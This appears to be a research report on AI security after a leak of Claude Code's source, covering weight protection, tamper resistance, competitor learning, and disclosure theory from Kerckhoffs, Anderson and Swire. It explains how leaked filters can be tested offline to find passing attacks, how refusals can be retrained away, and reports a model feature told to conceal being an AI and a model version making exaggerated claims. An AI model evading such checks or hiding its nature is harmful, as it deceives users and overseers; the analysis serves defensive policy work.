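Another approach is to seal the weights inside hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists from industry, government and elsewhere which areas of AI security mattered most. Protecting weights and other sensitive material while a computer is using them came fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Such hardware could in principle let a customer run a model on its own premises without being able to copy it. It would not protect a copy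 that had escaped by another route.

Tamper resistance, by contrast, is meant to work even when the attacker has the weights. Developers try to train a model so that its safeguards survive further training by someone else. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have begun to use some of these techniques in models they release, but that people can still disable the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples.

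How well tamper resistance works is also hard to measure. In 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test, in some cases just a different random starting point, could defeat them. A defence that passes its designers' tests may therefore fail against someone who tries a few variations, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try as many as their resources allow.

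The most promising approach seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. Bengio and colleagues say this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach by filtering text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search.

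Filtering training data probably works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can remove specialist papers on dangerous viruses without making a coding assistant much worse, but a model needs largely the same knowledge to break into software as to fix it. Developers also have to decide what to remove before training, when they may not expect the weights to leave the company.

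## What can competitors learn from exposed internals?

Unlike attackers, who look for mistakes in exposed material, competitors may want to learn the developer's product plans, engineering patterns, countermeasures against copying, or the algorithmic secrets that let it train a better model with the same computing power. The Claude Code source revealed some plans, patterns and countermeasures, but not how Anthropic trains Claude, which would probably have been more useful to a rival.

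### Product plans

Axios reports that the Claude Code source included an unreleased feature that would have Claude review its latest session and apply the lessons in later conversations. Another would let it keep working in the background while the user was away. *Inside Claude Code* identifies this background agent as Kairos, and says its autoDream component merges duplicates and removes contradictions in the agent's memory. It also lists Ultraplan, which sends demanding work to the cloud, and Buddy, a companion for the user that InfoQ compares to a Tamagotchi.

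Rivals can see from this list what Anthropic thought was worth building, but not which features it will release or whether customers will want them. The advantage of knowing about a feature early also ends once Anthropic releases it. Axios notes that Anthropic had already launched one feature on the list, the ability to control Claude Code from a phone or another browser.

The source also contained traces of unfinished work. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 8 of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The paper interprets this increase as a sign that Anthropic had tuned the model to jump to conclusions. The figures are equally consistent with version 8 being an unfinished model that Anthropic later fixed.

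*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It describes an experiment in Claude Code that applied only to Anthropic's internal builds, with instructions to use fewer than 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 at the end of a turn. A competitor could try the same limits in an afternoon, but couldn't learn from the instructions alone whether the experiment had worked.

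Plans can also leak in other ways. InfoQ reports that less than a week before the Claude Code leak, people found internal documents about an upcoming model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly accessible data cache.

### Engineering patterns

Long conversations are a problem for every coding agent because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic's harness deals with this by always keeping a short index of the agent's memory in the context. The index points to files of notes, which the harness loads only when the agent needs them. Older records stay outside the context, but the agent can search them.

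If the conversation still gets too long, the harness first shortens old tool results, then writes a structured summary of the session. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation and adds back recently used files, current plans and relevant instructions. Barbaste and colleagues found the exact settings, including that compression starts when the conversation comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit and that the harness then restores up to five files. An experienced team could probably have worked out the general design, but knowing settings like these may save it some trial and error.

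Permissions also work in layers. Claude Code first applies fixed rules, then has a model judge how risky an action is, and finally asks the user. Background agents can't ask the user, so the harness denies any action that would need approval.

Barbaste and colleagues compare Claude Code closely with OpenAI's Codex:

| | Claude Code (March 2026 source) | Codex (July 2026 release) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on an action | Fixed rules, a model that judges risk, then the user | Fixed rules, customers' own checks, a model that reviews the action, then operating-system limits |
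| Sandbox | Optional | Built in on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Tools | 43, some of which the model looks up only when needed | 25 to 30, with a similar lookup |
| Memory between sessions | Files of notes for each project | An agent extracts and organises notes from past sessions |
| System prompt | Assembled by the program from a dozen or more sections | Written for each model and delivered from OpenAI's servers |

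Codex and Claude Code solve the same problems in broadly similar ways. The main difference is that Codex relies more on limits the operating system enforces, and Claude Code more on successive reviews. Barbaste and colleagues read the code but did not run the agents on the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which design works better. They also compared a March version of Claude Code with a July version of Codex. They used Claude Code for much of the analysis and say they checked the findings against the source.

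The table includes Codex because OpenAI publishes its code, so competitors could legally study a leading harness in detail even before the Claude Code leak. They can sometimes reuse a harness too. Alibaba's Qwen Code, for example, is a fork of Google's open-source Gemini CLI.

### Did rivals copy the leaked source?

Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of the eleven agents in April and again in July, and concluded that "convergence became imitation". By July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for the points where a customer can insert a check, such as "PreToolUse", and could import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands had begun reading plugins in Claude Code's format. OpenCode looks for add-on instructions in the folder where Claude Code keeps them.

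These are clear examples of copying, but they are weak evidence that anyone used the leak. Customers need to know the names and formats to write their own checks and plugins for Claude Code, and the sessions and settings are stored on their own computers. A rival could learn all of this from the documentation or by installing the product. It also has an obvious reason to copy these parts, since compatibility makes it easier for customers to switch.

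Similarities deeper inside the programs would be stronger evidence of copying. In April, Claude Code was the only agent in the study that left out some tool descriptions until the model searched for them. By July, Codex and an agent called Hermes did so too. But they find the right tool with a ranked search, whereas Claude Code matches keywords, so their developers may have taken the idea without the code. They may also have thought of it themselves, because any agent with dozens of tools wastes space by describing all of them in every request.

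The study also contradicts itself about one similarity. Claude Code and OpenHands both put the unchanging part of the system prompt first, so that the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. One passage says OpenHands arrived at this design independently, and another says it adopted the design from Claude Code. The shared design isn't enough to show which account is right, because anyone who wants to save money on repeated prompts has a reason to arrange them this way.

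Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic also published four articles on building agents, which recommend simple loops, a few well-designed tools, and a lead agent that delegates work to others. Barbaste and colleagues find that the agents they studied largely follow this advice, but do not determine whether the agents' makers had read it or had learned the same lessons from experience. They suggest interviewing the engineers and studying the code's history to find out.

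In code comments, Hermes's developers credit OpenCode, Codex and two other projects for ideas. The study reports no comparable credit to the leaked source, but a company that had used it probably wouldn't say so in a public file. The study gives no clear example of an agent that needed the leaked code, apart from claw-code, which began as an open response to the leak.

*Harness Engineering* itself may be a more important way for the lessons to spread. An earlier comparison of coding agents left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the source, but the leak allowed Barbaste and colleagues to include it. Engineers whose employers forbid them to open the leaked files can now read the paper's detailed description of the design, much like the specification in a clean-room rewrite.

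### How much is a harness worth without the model?

Barbaste and colleagues include Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness has a core of only about 100 lines. Its makers reported a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with reported scores of 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These results show that a good model can solve many programming problems without half a million lines of code around it, but they can't be used to rank the harnesses because the developers used different models and ran their own tests. Much of the remaining code in a commercial harness handles safety, convenience, cost control and recovery from errors.

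This is compatible with the earlier finding that the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. A poor harness lowers a model's performance, but a competitor can avoid this by using one of the good harnesses that are already public.

A leaked harness can still help a company that has its own model. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a simple harness. Better long-term memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while changes to the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. The improved harness also helped models from other families. If these results hold more widely, a rival would gain more from the memory design in the Claude Code source than from its prompts. But the experiment suggests that a rival could get similar improvements through automated search,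 without seeing anyone's code.

Some of Claude Code won't transfer easily to other models because it relies on features specific to Claude. Anthropic can also change the model and harness together, while the March source contains a harness designed for Anthropic's models at that time.

Market evidence on the value of keeping a harness private is mixed. In May, Google announced that a closed-source product would replace Gemini CLI, which suggests that it saw some value in keeping a harness private. In June, SpaceX announced a $60 billion acquisition of the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. That price includes customers, staff and a brand, so it is weak evidence of what the code alone would be worth to someone who copied it.

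### Countermeasures against copying

The Claude Code source also contained measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. These measures were meant to make recordings of Claude Code's traffic less useful as training data.

Disclosure harms a countermeasure like this more than it harms Claude Code's memory system, which works just as well after a competitor has read about it. A competitor that knows about the countermeasure may check its data more carefully or collect it in another way. Anthropic can respond by changing the countermeasure or by using its own servers, whose code was not in the leak, to look for suspicious accounts.

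Claude Code had a feature called undercover mode, which instructed the model not to mention internal code names, unreleased version numbers or the fact that it was an AI when it contributed to public software projects. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to test unannounced models without revealing them. The leak exposed several of the names the feature was meant to hide, so competitors can now recognise them if they appear elsewhere. However, Anthropic can easily choose new names for future models.

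### Algorithmic secrets

Anthropic appears to guard its research methods more carefully than its product code. The evaluation organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company may have other reasons for keeping such evidence private, but METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

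Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. If Kaplan is right, a competitor can't match Anthropic just by buying the same number of processors.

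Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly methods improve. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then related each model's position to the computing power its developer had used for training:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

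A rough way to value stolen or leaked methods is by the development time they save a competitor. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, methods that would have taken the competitor m months to develop are worth as much as multiplying its training compute by 6^(m/12). Saving three months is then equivalent to having about 1.6 times the compute, and saving six months to having about 2.4 times. A competitor that expected to spend $100 million on a training run could get the same result for about $64 million with a three-month gain, or $41 million with a six-month gain.

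The estimate of k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which family one uses. The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Value of three months | Value of six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times the compute | 1.0 times |
| 4 times (from Llama 2) | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
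| 20 times (from Llama 3.1) | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 50 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |

The calculation assumes that methods improve steadily and that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test the assumption about scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, so the assumption of steady improvement is also doubtful, and a rate estimated in 2025 may be out of date.

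The estimate also assumes that the competitor gets everything it needs, can use it at once, and knew none of it before. But a method may depend on particular data or hardware, and the competitor may have discovered some of it already. If the competitor already had half the methods that make up a six-month lead, the leak would be equivalent to having about 1.6 times the compute, not 2.4 times.

A single leak also wouldn't help a competitor keep up afterwards. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and models the speed of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a company with as much research labour as the leader but half the research compute would progress at about 73% of the leader's speed, so it could catch up using the leaked methods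 and then fall behind again.

### Papers, staff and distillation

Competitors can also learn from each other by reading published papers and hiring each other's staff. Papers are the cheapest source and carry little legal risk, but a company can leave out whatever it considers most valuable. Staff who change employers may know things their old company never wrote down, including which experiments failed. Knowing about those failures can be as useful as a finished method, because it saves the new employer from repeating them. A leaked file can reach far more people than a former employee can, but it doesn't come with anyone to explain it.

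Distillation, by contrast, can transfer some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. In February 2026, Anthropic said competitors had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. The total shows how much effort went into copying Claude, but not how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting the practice as a serious threat.

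Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because these models may benefit from the computing power used to train another model. Distillation may therefore be more useful to a company far behind than a leaked harness, which contains none of Claude's abilities. Algorithmic secrets could be more useful to a company near the front, since it could combine them with its own methods and might overtake the developer they came from.

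### Does a faster rival make AI less secure?

A competitor that learns better training methods may build a dangerous model sooner. One more company would then have to protect its weights and prevent misuse, and the leading developer might cut its safety tests short to stay ahead.

Faster rivals could also make it harder for developers to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures for this. A company that had made no such commitment could use leaked methods to pass the others while they waited.

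On the scale Ho and colleagues use, the most capable models improved by 0.55 points a year, with about 0.3 of that coming from better methods alone. Three months of better methods would therefore move a competitor forward by about 0.07 points, or roughly seven weeks of progress at the frontier. Given the uncertainty in their estimate, the gain could be anywhere from about two to twelve weeks. Ho and colleagues also judged that the leading companies were probably only a few months apart, so the developer's lead may have been small already.

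How a competitor would use those weeks is even less clear. It might be more careful than the company it was catching up with, and the leader might not have spent the extra time on safety. The effect also depends on whether the methods go to one company or to everyone. A thief that keeps them secret gains on all its competitors. If they become public, every developer with enough computing power can use them, so the leading companies may all move faster while their order stays much the same.

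## When does disclosure help attackers more than defenders?

Adversa AI and Phoenix Security read the leaked Claude Code source to find and report flaws, but a criminal could have used the same files to find flaws to exploit. Whether a disclosure makes a system less safe depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, which varies by field. For example, cryptographers usually publish their designs and armies usually hide theirs, both for good reasons.

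### Kerckhoffs's principle

The cryptographers' rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. One is that the system must not need to be secret and can fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Another is that its users can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

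Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the equipment, such as code books, tables and machines. The French army used a code book at the time. The enemy could capture a copy from any officer who carried one, so in practice only the most senior commanders could use the cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach the system openly, and did not mind if neighbouring countries copied it.

Claude Shannon, who set out a mathematical theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made the same assumption. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives Shannon's version as "The enemy knows the system."

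A cipher still needs a secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. People can use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited damage. And if a computer picks the key at random, its owner can calculate how hard it is to guess, which nobody can do for a hidden design. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and an attacker trying a trillion a second would take about five billion billion years to try half of them.

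Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows the design, and they confine whatever must stay secret to something small that they can replace. A leak of the design then does little harm to security. Disclosure can still be harmful when a developer was relying on nobody seeing the design, because a leak removes that protection. Most large programs also contain mistakes that their developers don't know about, and these may have gone unexploited only because nobody had looked at them.

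Publishing a known flaw can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. A source code leak helps attackers less directly, because they still have to find the flaws.

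Specialists disagree about how much secrecy helps. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argues that it usually contributes only to a false sense of security. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, says that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but that nobody should depend on it as the main protection. Kerckhoffs's rule is compatible with both views, since a designer can prepare for a design to become public and still keep it private.

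### Does an AI model have a key?

Some parts of an AI system have real keys. Access tokens are random and the developer can revoke them, and stored weights can be encrypted so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. But these keys only control who can reach the model, and most people who try to misuse a commercial model already have access through an ordinary account.

The weights fail CITP's first test because the developer can't cheaply give every customer different weights or replace them after a theft. They are a little like a key, in that they are a long list of numbers the developer keeps secret, but they are valuable in themselves, while a key is useful only for opening something else.

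A model's training to refuse harmful requests has no equivalent of a key. A lock with a 128-bit key opens for only one of 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A model's refusal depends on how the model interprets a request, and any of a very large number of wordings might get past it. Nobody knows how many of them work, so nobody can calculate how long an attacker will need to find one.

The hidden check in MELON, a defence against prompt injection, was closer to a key, because attacks succeeded less often when attackers didn't know about it. But the check was part of the defence's design, so under Kerckhoffs's principle its developers should have assumed that attackers knew about it. A developer could instead choose one of several checks at random for each request. This would help against attacks that beat only some of the checks, but not against an attack that beats all of them.

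Sandboxes and permission rules can meet Kerckhoffs's standard more easily because ordinary software enforces them. An attacker who has read a rule still can't get past it unless the software has a bug.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Supporters of open-source software go further than Kerckhoffs and argue that publishing a design makes it safer. Bellovin and Bush write in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (2002) that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses their designers had missed. Opponents reply that attackers can study published code too.

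In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under certain conditions the two effects cancel out. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so the remaining ones become steadily harder to find. After long testing, the rate at which new flaws turn up is roughly

E ≈ K / t

Here t is the time people have already spent testing, and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing time halves the rate.

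Now suppose the developer withholds the source and this makes each flaw λ times harder to find. In t hours, testers do only as much as they would have done in t/λ hours with the source. They leave more flaws behind, which by itself would raise the rate to λK/t. But attackers don't have the source either, so they also work λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back down to K/t.

For example, if K is 1, λ is 5 and t is 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw whether everyone has the source or nobody does. When everyone has it, testers have already removed most of the easy flaws. Without it, more flaws remain, but each is harder to see.

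The same symmetry appears in a simple model of a race to find flaws. If attackers find flaws at rate a and defenders at rate d, attackers are the first to find a fraction a / (a + d) of all discovered flaws.

| Effect of disclosure | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Attackers are first to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Attackers ten times faster, defenders twice as fast | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |
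| Attackers ten times faster, defenders no faster | 10 | 3 | 77% |

Even when attackers' share of the flaws stays at 25%, they find those flaws ten times sooner. That matters for a program that changes quickly, because the developer might have rewritten the code before a slower search found many of them.

The full argument rests on four assumptions, which Anderson states in a later book chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and the developer must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson stresses, "I have not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent", and offers the result as a way to identify the conditions that matter.

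Real systems often break these conditions. For instance, developers can be slow to fix flaws. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. He also describes giving one company nine months' warning before publishing a flaw, and says its departments spent all nine months arguing over whose fault it was.

Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks had protected cash machine PINs with the same obscure family of security processors for about 20 years. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws had lasted that long because the processors' obscurity kept people from looking for them.

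### How a leak differs from planned publication

Anderson's calculation compares a system that has always been open with one that has always been closed. A leak opens a closed system suddenly, so the calculation applies to it only after it has been tested as much as if it had always been open.

Suppose the developer's engineers have spent 10,000 hours testing a program with access to its source code. Attackers without the source take five times as long, so they need about 50,000 hours to find the next flaw. When the source leaks, that immediately falls to 10,000 hours. Defenders would have to test with the source for another 40,000 hours to bring it back to 50,000.

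The leak doesn't speed up the developer's engineers, because they already had the code. Any gain for defenders has to come from outsiders who read the code and report what they find. In the race above, the defenders' rate of 3 might include both groups. If outsiders had been finding one in nine of the flaws that defenders found, and the leak makes them ten times faster, the defenders' total rate only doubles, which is the case in which attackers find 62.5% of the flaws first. If outsiders had been finding half, the same speed-up would raise the defenders' rate to 16.5, and attackers would find about 38% first.

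These multipliers are invented, but they show what the result depends on. A leak helps defenders more if the product already had many capable outside testers who are willing to use leaked code. Adversa and Phoenix were willing to use the leaked Claude Code source, but other researchers may have stayed away because their employers or lawyers objected. Takedown notices also make the code harder to find for researchers who obey the law, while criminals can use any surviving copy.

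Before publishing its code, a developer can take steps that favour defenders. It can search for flaws, remove credentials, set up a way to report problems, have staff ready to fix them and give a few trusted researchers early access. An open licence then lets other companies use the program, which gives them a reason to look for flaws and contribute repairs. A developer whose code has leaked has to do all of this while attackers are already reading it.

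A developer that keeps its code private has not necessarily judged that to be safer. Peter Swire, a US law professor, separates security motives from competitive ones in a paper that Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company might gain security by publishing a program but still decline because its competitors would benefit too.

### Swire's model: when hiding a defence works

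*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001, working draft) uses a pit covered by leaves to explain why armies and programmers gave opposite advice about secrecy. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against someone who has already seen it, or whose friends have.

According to the draft, hiding a defence is less useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and tell each other what they have learned. A defender can recover some of the advantage by replacing old hidden defences with new ones at random, so that what attackers learned earlier no longer helps them.

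Swire gives the example of a program with twelve possible ways to break in, eleven of which the designer has set with traps that make the program freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of choosing the safe route, while one with twelve copies is certain to find it and can then tell everyone else.

Surveillance can benefit from secrecy because a trespasser who passes a hidden camera usually learns nothing about it. The same reasoning suggests that an AI provider's private monitoring for suspicious accounts may benefit from secrecy more than its filters do. A user finds out at once when a filter blocks a request, but may never learn which pattern of requests led the provider to investigate.

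Swire's 2004 article sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a fact that anyone could look up | Open source: a cipher that is secure without secrecy |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a new flaw in software that many companies run |

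Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations have to protect themselves and nobody can reach them privately, and least when a single organisation controls the defence and can order changes. A hosted AI model is closer to the second case, since the provider runs the filters and can change them for every customer at once. Outsiders who read a leaked filter can suggest improvements but can't install them.

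The model doesn't produce a number because it ranks its variables only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out. When Swire posted the article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, one critic thought it exaggerated the difference between the two camps, since open-source programmers expect disclosure only of software that people distribute. Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) frames the question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography.

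In another exchange on the list, Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that there is no such thing as a first-time attack on software, because an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true of a program running on someone else's system. His answer applies to a hosted AI model, but not to a leaked copy of the model or its filter, which an attacker can run as often as needed.

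Suppose a hosted filter misses one in every 1,000 variations of an attack, and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. An attacker would have about a 2% chance of success with each account and would need about 50 accounts on average. With a private copy of the filter, the attacker would still need about 1,000 attempts but could make them all offline, then use one account to send the variation that works.

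In practice, a provider would also learn from the blocked attempts. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* examines whether a system can gain some security by studying attackers' methods and adapting to them, much as Swire's defender moves the pits. A provider can do this only if attackers keep practising where it can see them.

### Are weaknesses involving AI harder to patch?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing their views on disclosure from software security. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model. OpenAI had held back the larger versions in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics of that decision had used the arguments programmers make about disclosing software flaws.

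Those arguments suit software because its flaws are unusually easy to fix. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In other fields a fix may be slow, expensive or impossible. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and publishing the method didn't make that cheaper.

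Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. From cases like this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

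This argument concerns weaknesses in society that people exploit with AI, so it doesn't directly show that weaknesses inside an AI model are hard to repair. But Shevlane and Dafoe's questions apply to both. For example, they ask whether a superficial change could remove a weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system, and whether one organisation can impose the fix or many people have to act.

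The benefit to attackers also depends on how likely they were to get the knowledge anyway, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Disclosure makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For example, leaked weights matter most to people who can run a model but can't afford to train one, and an unpublished research idea matters most to experts who had nearly reached it.

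Several AI researchers disagreed with withholding GPT-2. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such models to expose malicious uses and guard against them. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, published it partly because they thought malicious people could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

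Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this argument covers only the most capable attackers. A government may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but many less skilled people can't. They add that the defenders may be large technology companies, which could often have made the same discovery without the publication. This second point is even stronger for a leak, since the developer already knew what was in its own files.

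Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same work, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That makes sense for people deciding whether to publish. But someone assessing the damage after a leak no longer has that decision to make, and should take into account whatever was about to become public anyway.

### A harness bug, a filter rule and a learned weakness

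A bug in an agent harness fits Anderson's assumptions fairly well. Harnesses contain many separate mistakes, and a developer can usually fix one by changing a small amount of code. Customers run the program on their own computers, so attackers can try as often as they like. Swire's reasoning therefore implies that hiding the code was never a strong defence, as researchers had shown with Claude Code before the leak. A leak helps both attackers and outside researchers, and the outcome depends mainly on how quickly the developer reacts.

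Disclosure helps attackers more when copies of a program don't update. Anderson describes an argument by Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, that if flaws are unrelated, finding and fixing them may do more harm than good. Fixing one flaw out of many barely improves the patched program, but announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. An unmaintained fork of Claude Code would be one of those unpatched copies. Rescorla's argument is weaker for the official program, because automatic updates leave fewer copies unpatched.

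A filter rule on the provider's servers is closer to Swire's military case. While the rule is secret, attackers have to test it where the provider can observe them. A leak removes that protection and does little to help the defence, since only the provider can change the rule. However, the provider can replace a list of blocked terms within hours, so the attackers' advantage may be short.

Changing a trained filter takes longer. Grover's developers used a detector to screen out the fake articles it recognised, and the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered after they trained it on many of those articles. Someone with a leaked filter could screen attacks in the same way, and the provider would need examples of the successful ones before it could retrain the filter. The provider could make the filter stricter straight away, but that would block more legitimate work.

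A weakness that a model has learned is the hardest of these to repair. Suppose a leaked test report shows that a model tends to comply with harmful requests when the user presents them in a particular way. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct, and training the model on examples of the problem may fix those examples but miss similar ones. Related models may share the weakness, so the report could also help people attack the developer's other products.

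Attackers have an advantage when a system has many rare flaws, as Anderson calculated. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find, an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%. A model that accepts any text may similarly have countless unusual wordings that get past its training. Its flaws are probably less independent than those in Anderson's example, which could help the developer if one round of training removes many at once.

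Of the three, disclosing a learned weakness therefore seems likely to favour attackers for longest. How much it helps them is less certain, because the tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker might have found another weakness without the report. The developer can also put a filter in front of the hosted model to catch the reported technique while it retrains the model. People running leaked weights would have less use for the report, because they can train the refusals away.

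## What happened after earlier source code leaks, and does AI change the pattern?

Before Anthropic's leak, Microsoft in 2004, Symantec in 2012 and F5 in 2025 all admitted that outsiders had obtained their private source code. In each case, a related flaw or attack came to light within six months of the news, but nobody has shown that the leaks harmed any customers.

### Windows, 2004

On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were on the internet. eWEEK's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) counts 30,915 files, dated July 2000, and traces them to a computer at Mainsoft, a company that had licensed the code from Microsoft. The files included components of Internet Explorer 5 but were only a small part of Windows, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004). Microsoft said nobody could build a working copy of Windows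 from them.

A Washington Post story reposted by Coker (2004) in *Re: Microsoft Says Parts of Source Code Were Leaked* quoted security expert Alan Paller as saying that a leak of any portion of Microsoft's source code "could dramatically increase the probability" of people finding flaws unknown to the company.

Four days after learning of the leak, Microsoft began investigating an attack on Internet Explorer that someone had allegedly worked out by studying the leaked files. Microsoft (2004) said its engineers had already found the flaw and fixed it in the newest version of the browser, but anyone using an older version was exposed.

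This is the clearest of the three cases, because someone seems to have found a flaw by reading leaked source. But the code was more than three years old, so it revealed more about old installations than about current ones. Similarly, the leaked Claude Code source reveals more about unmaintained forks than about the official program.

Microsoft worked with the FBI and wrote to people who had downloaded the code, telling them they had broken the law. It also arranged for warnings to appear when people searched for the files on several file-sharing networks. For security, it just advised customers to upgrade.

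### pcAnywhere, 2012

In 2006, thieves copied the source code for pcAnywhere, Symantec's program for controlling a computer remotely, and for several of the company's Norton security products. The theft became widely known only in January 2012, when a hacker group calling itself the Lords of Dharmaraja announced that it had Symantec source code.

Symantec published a white paper on 23 January. Its first recommendation was to uninstall pcAnywhere unless it was absolutely necessary, according to Qualys' *Current pcAnywhere Security Issues* (2012). Symantec advised customers who had to keep the software to shield it from the open internet, and offered free upgrades to people with old versions. Boston University's *Security Issue with pcAnywhere* describes a plan to block incoming pcAnywhere connections across the university's network.

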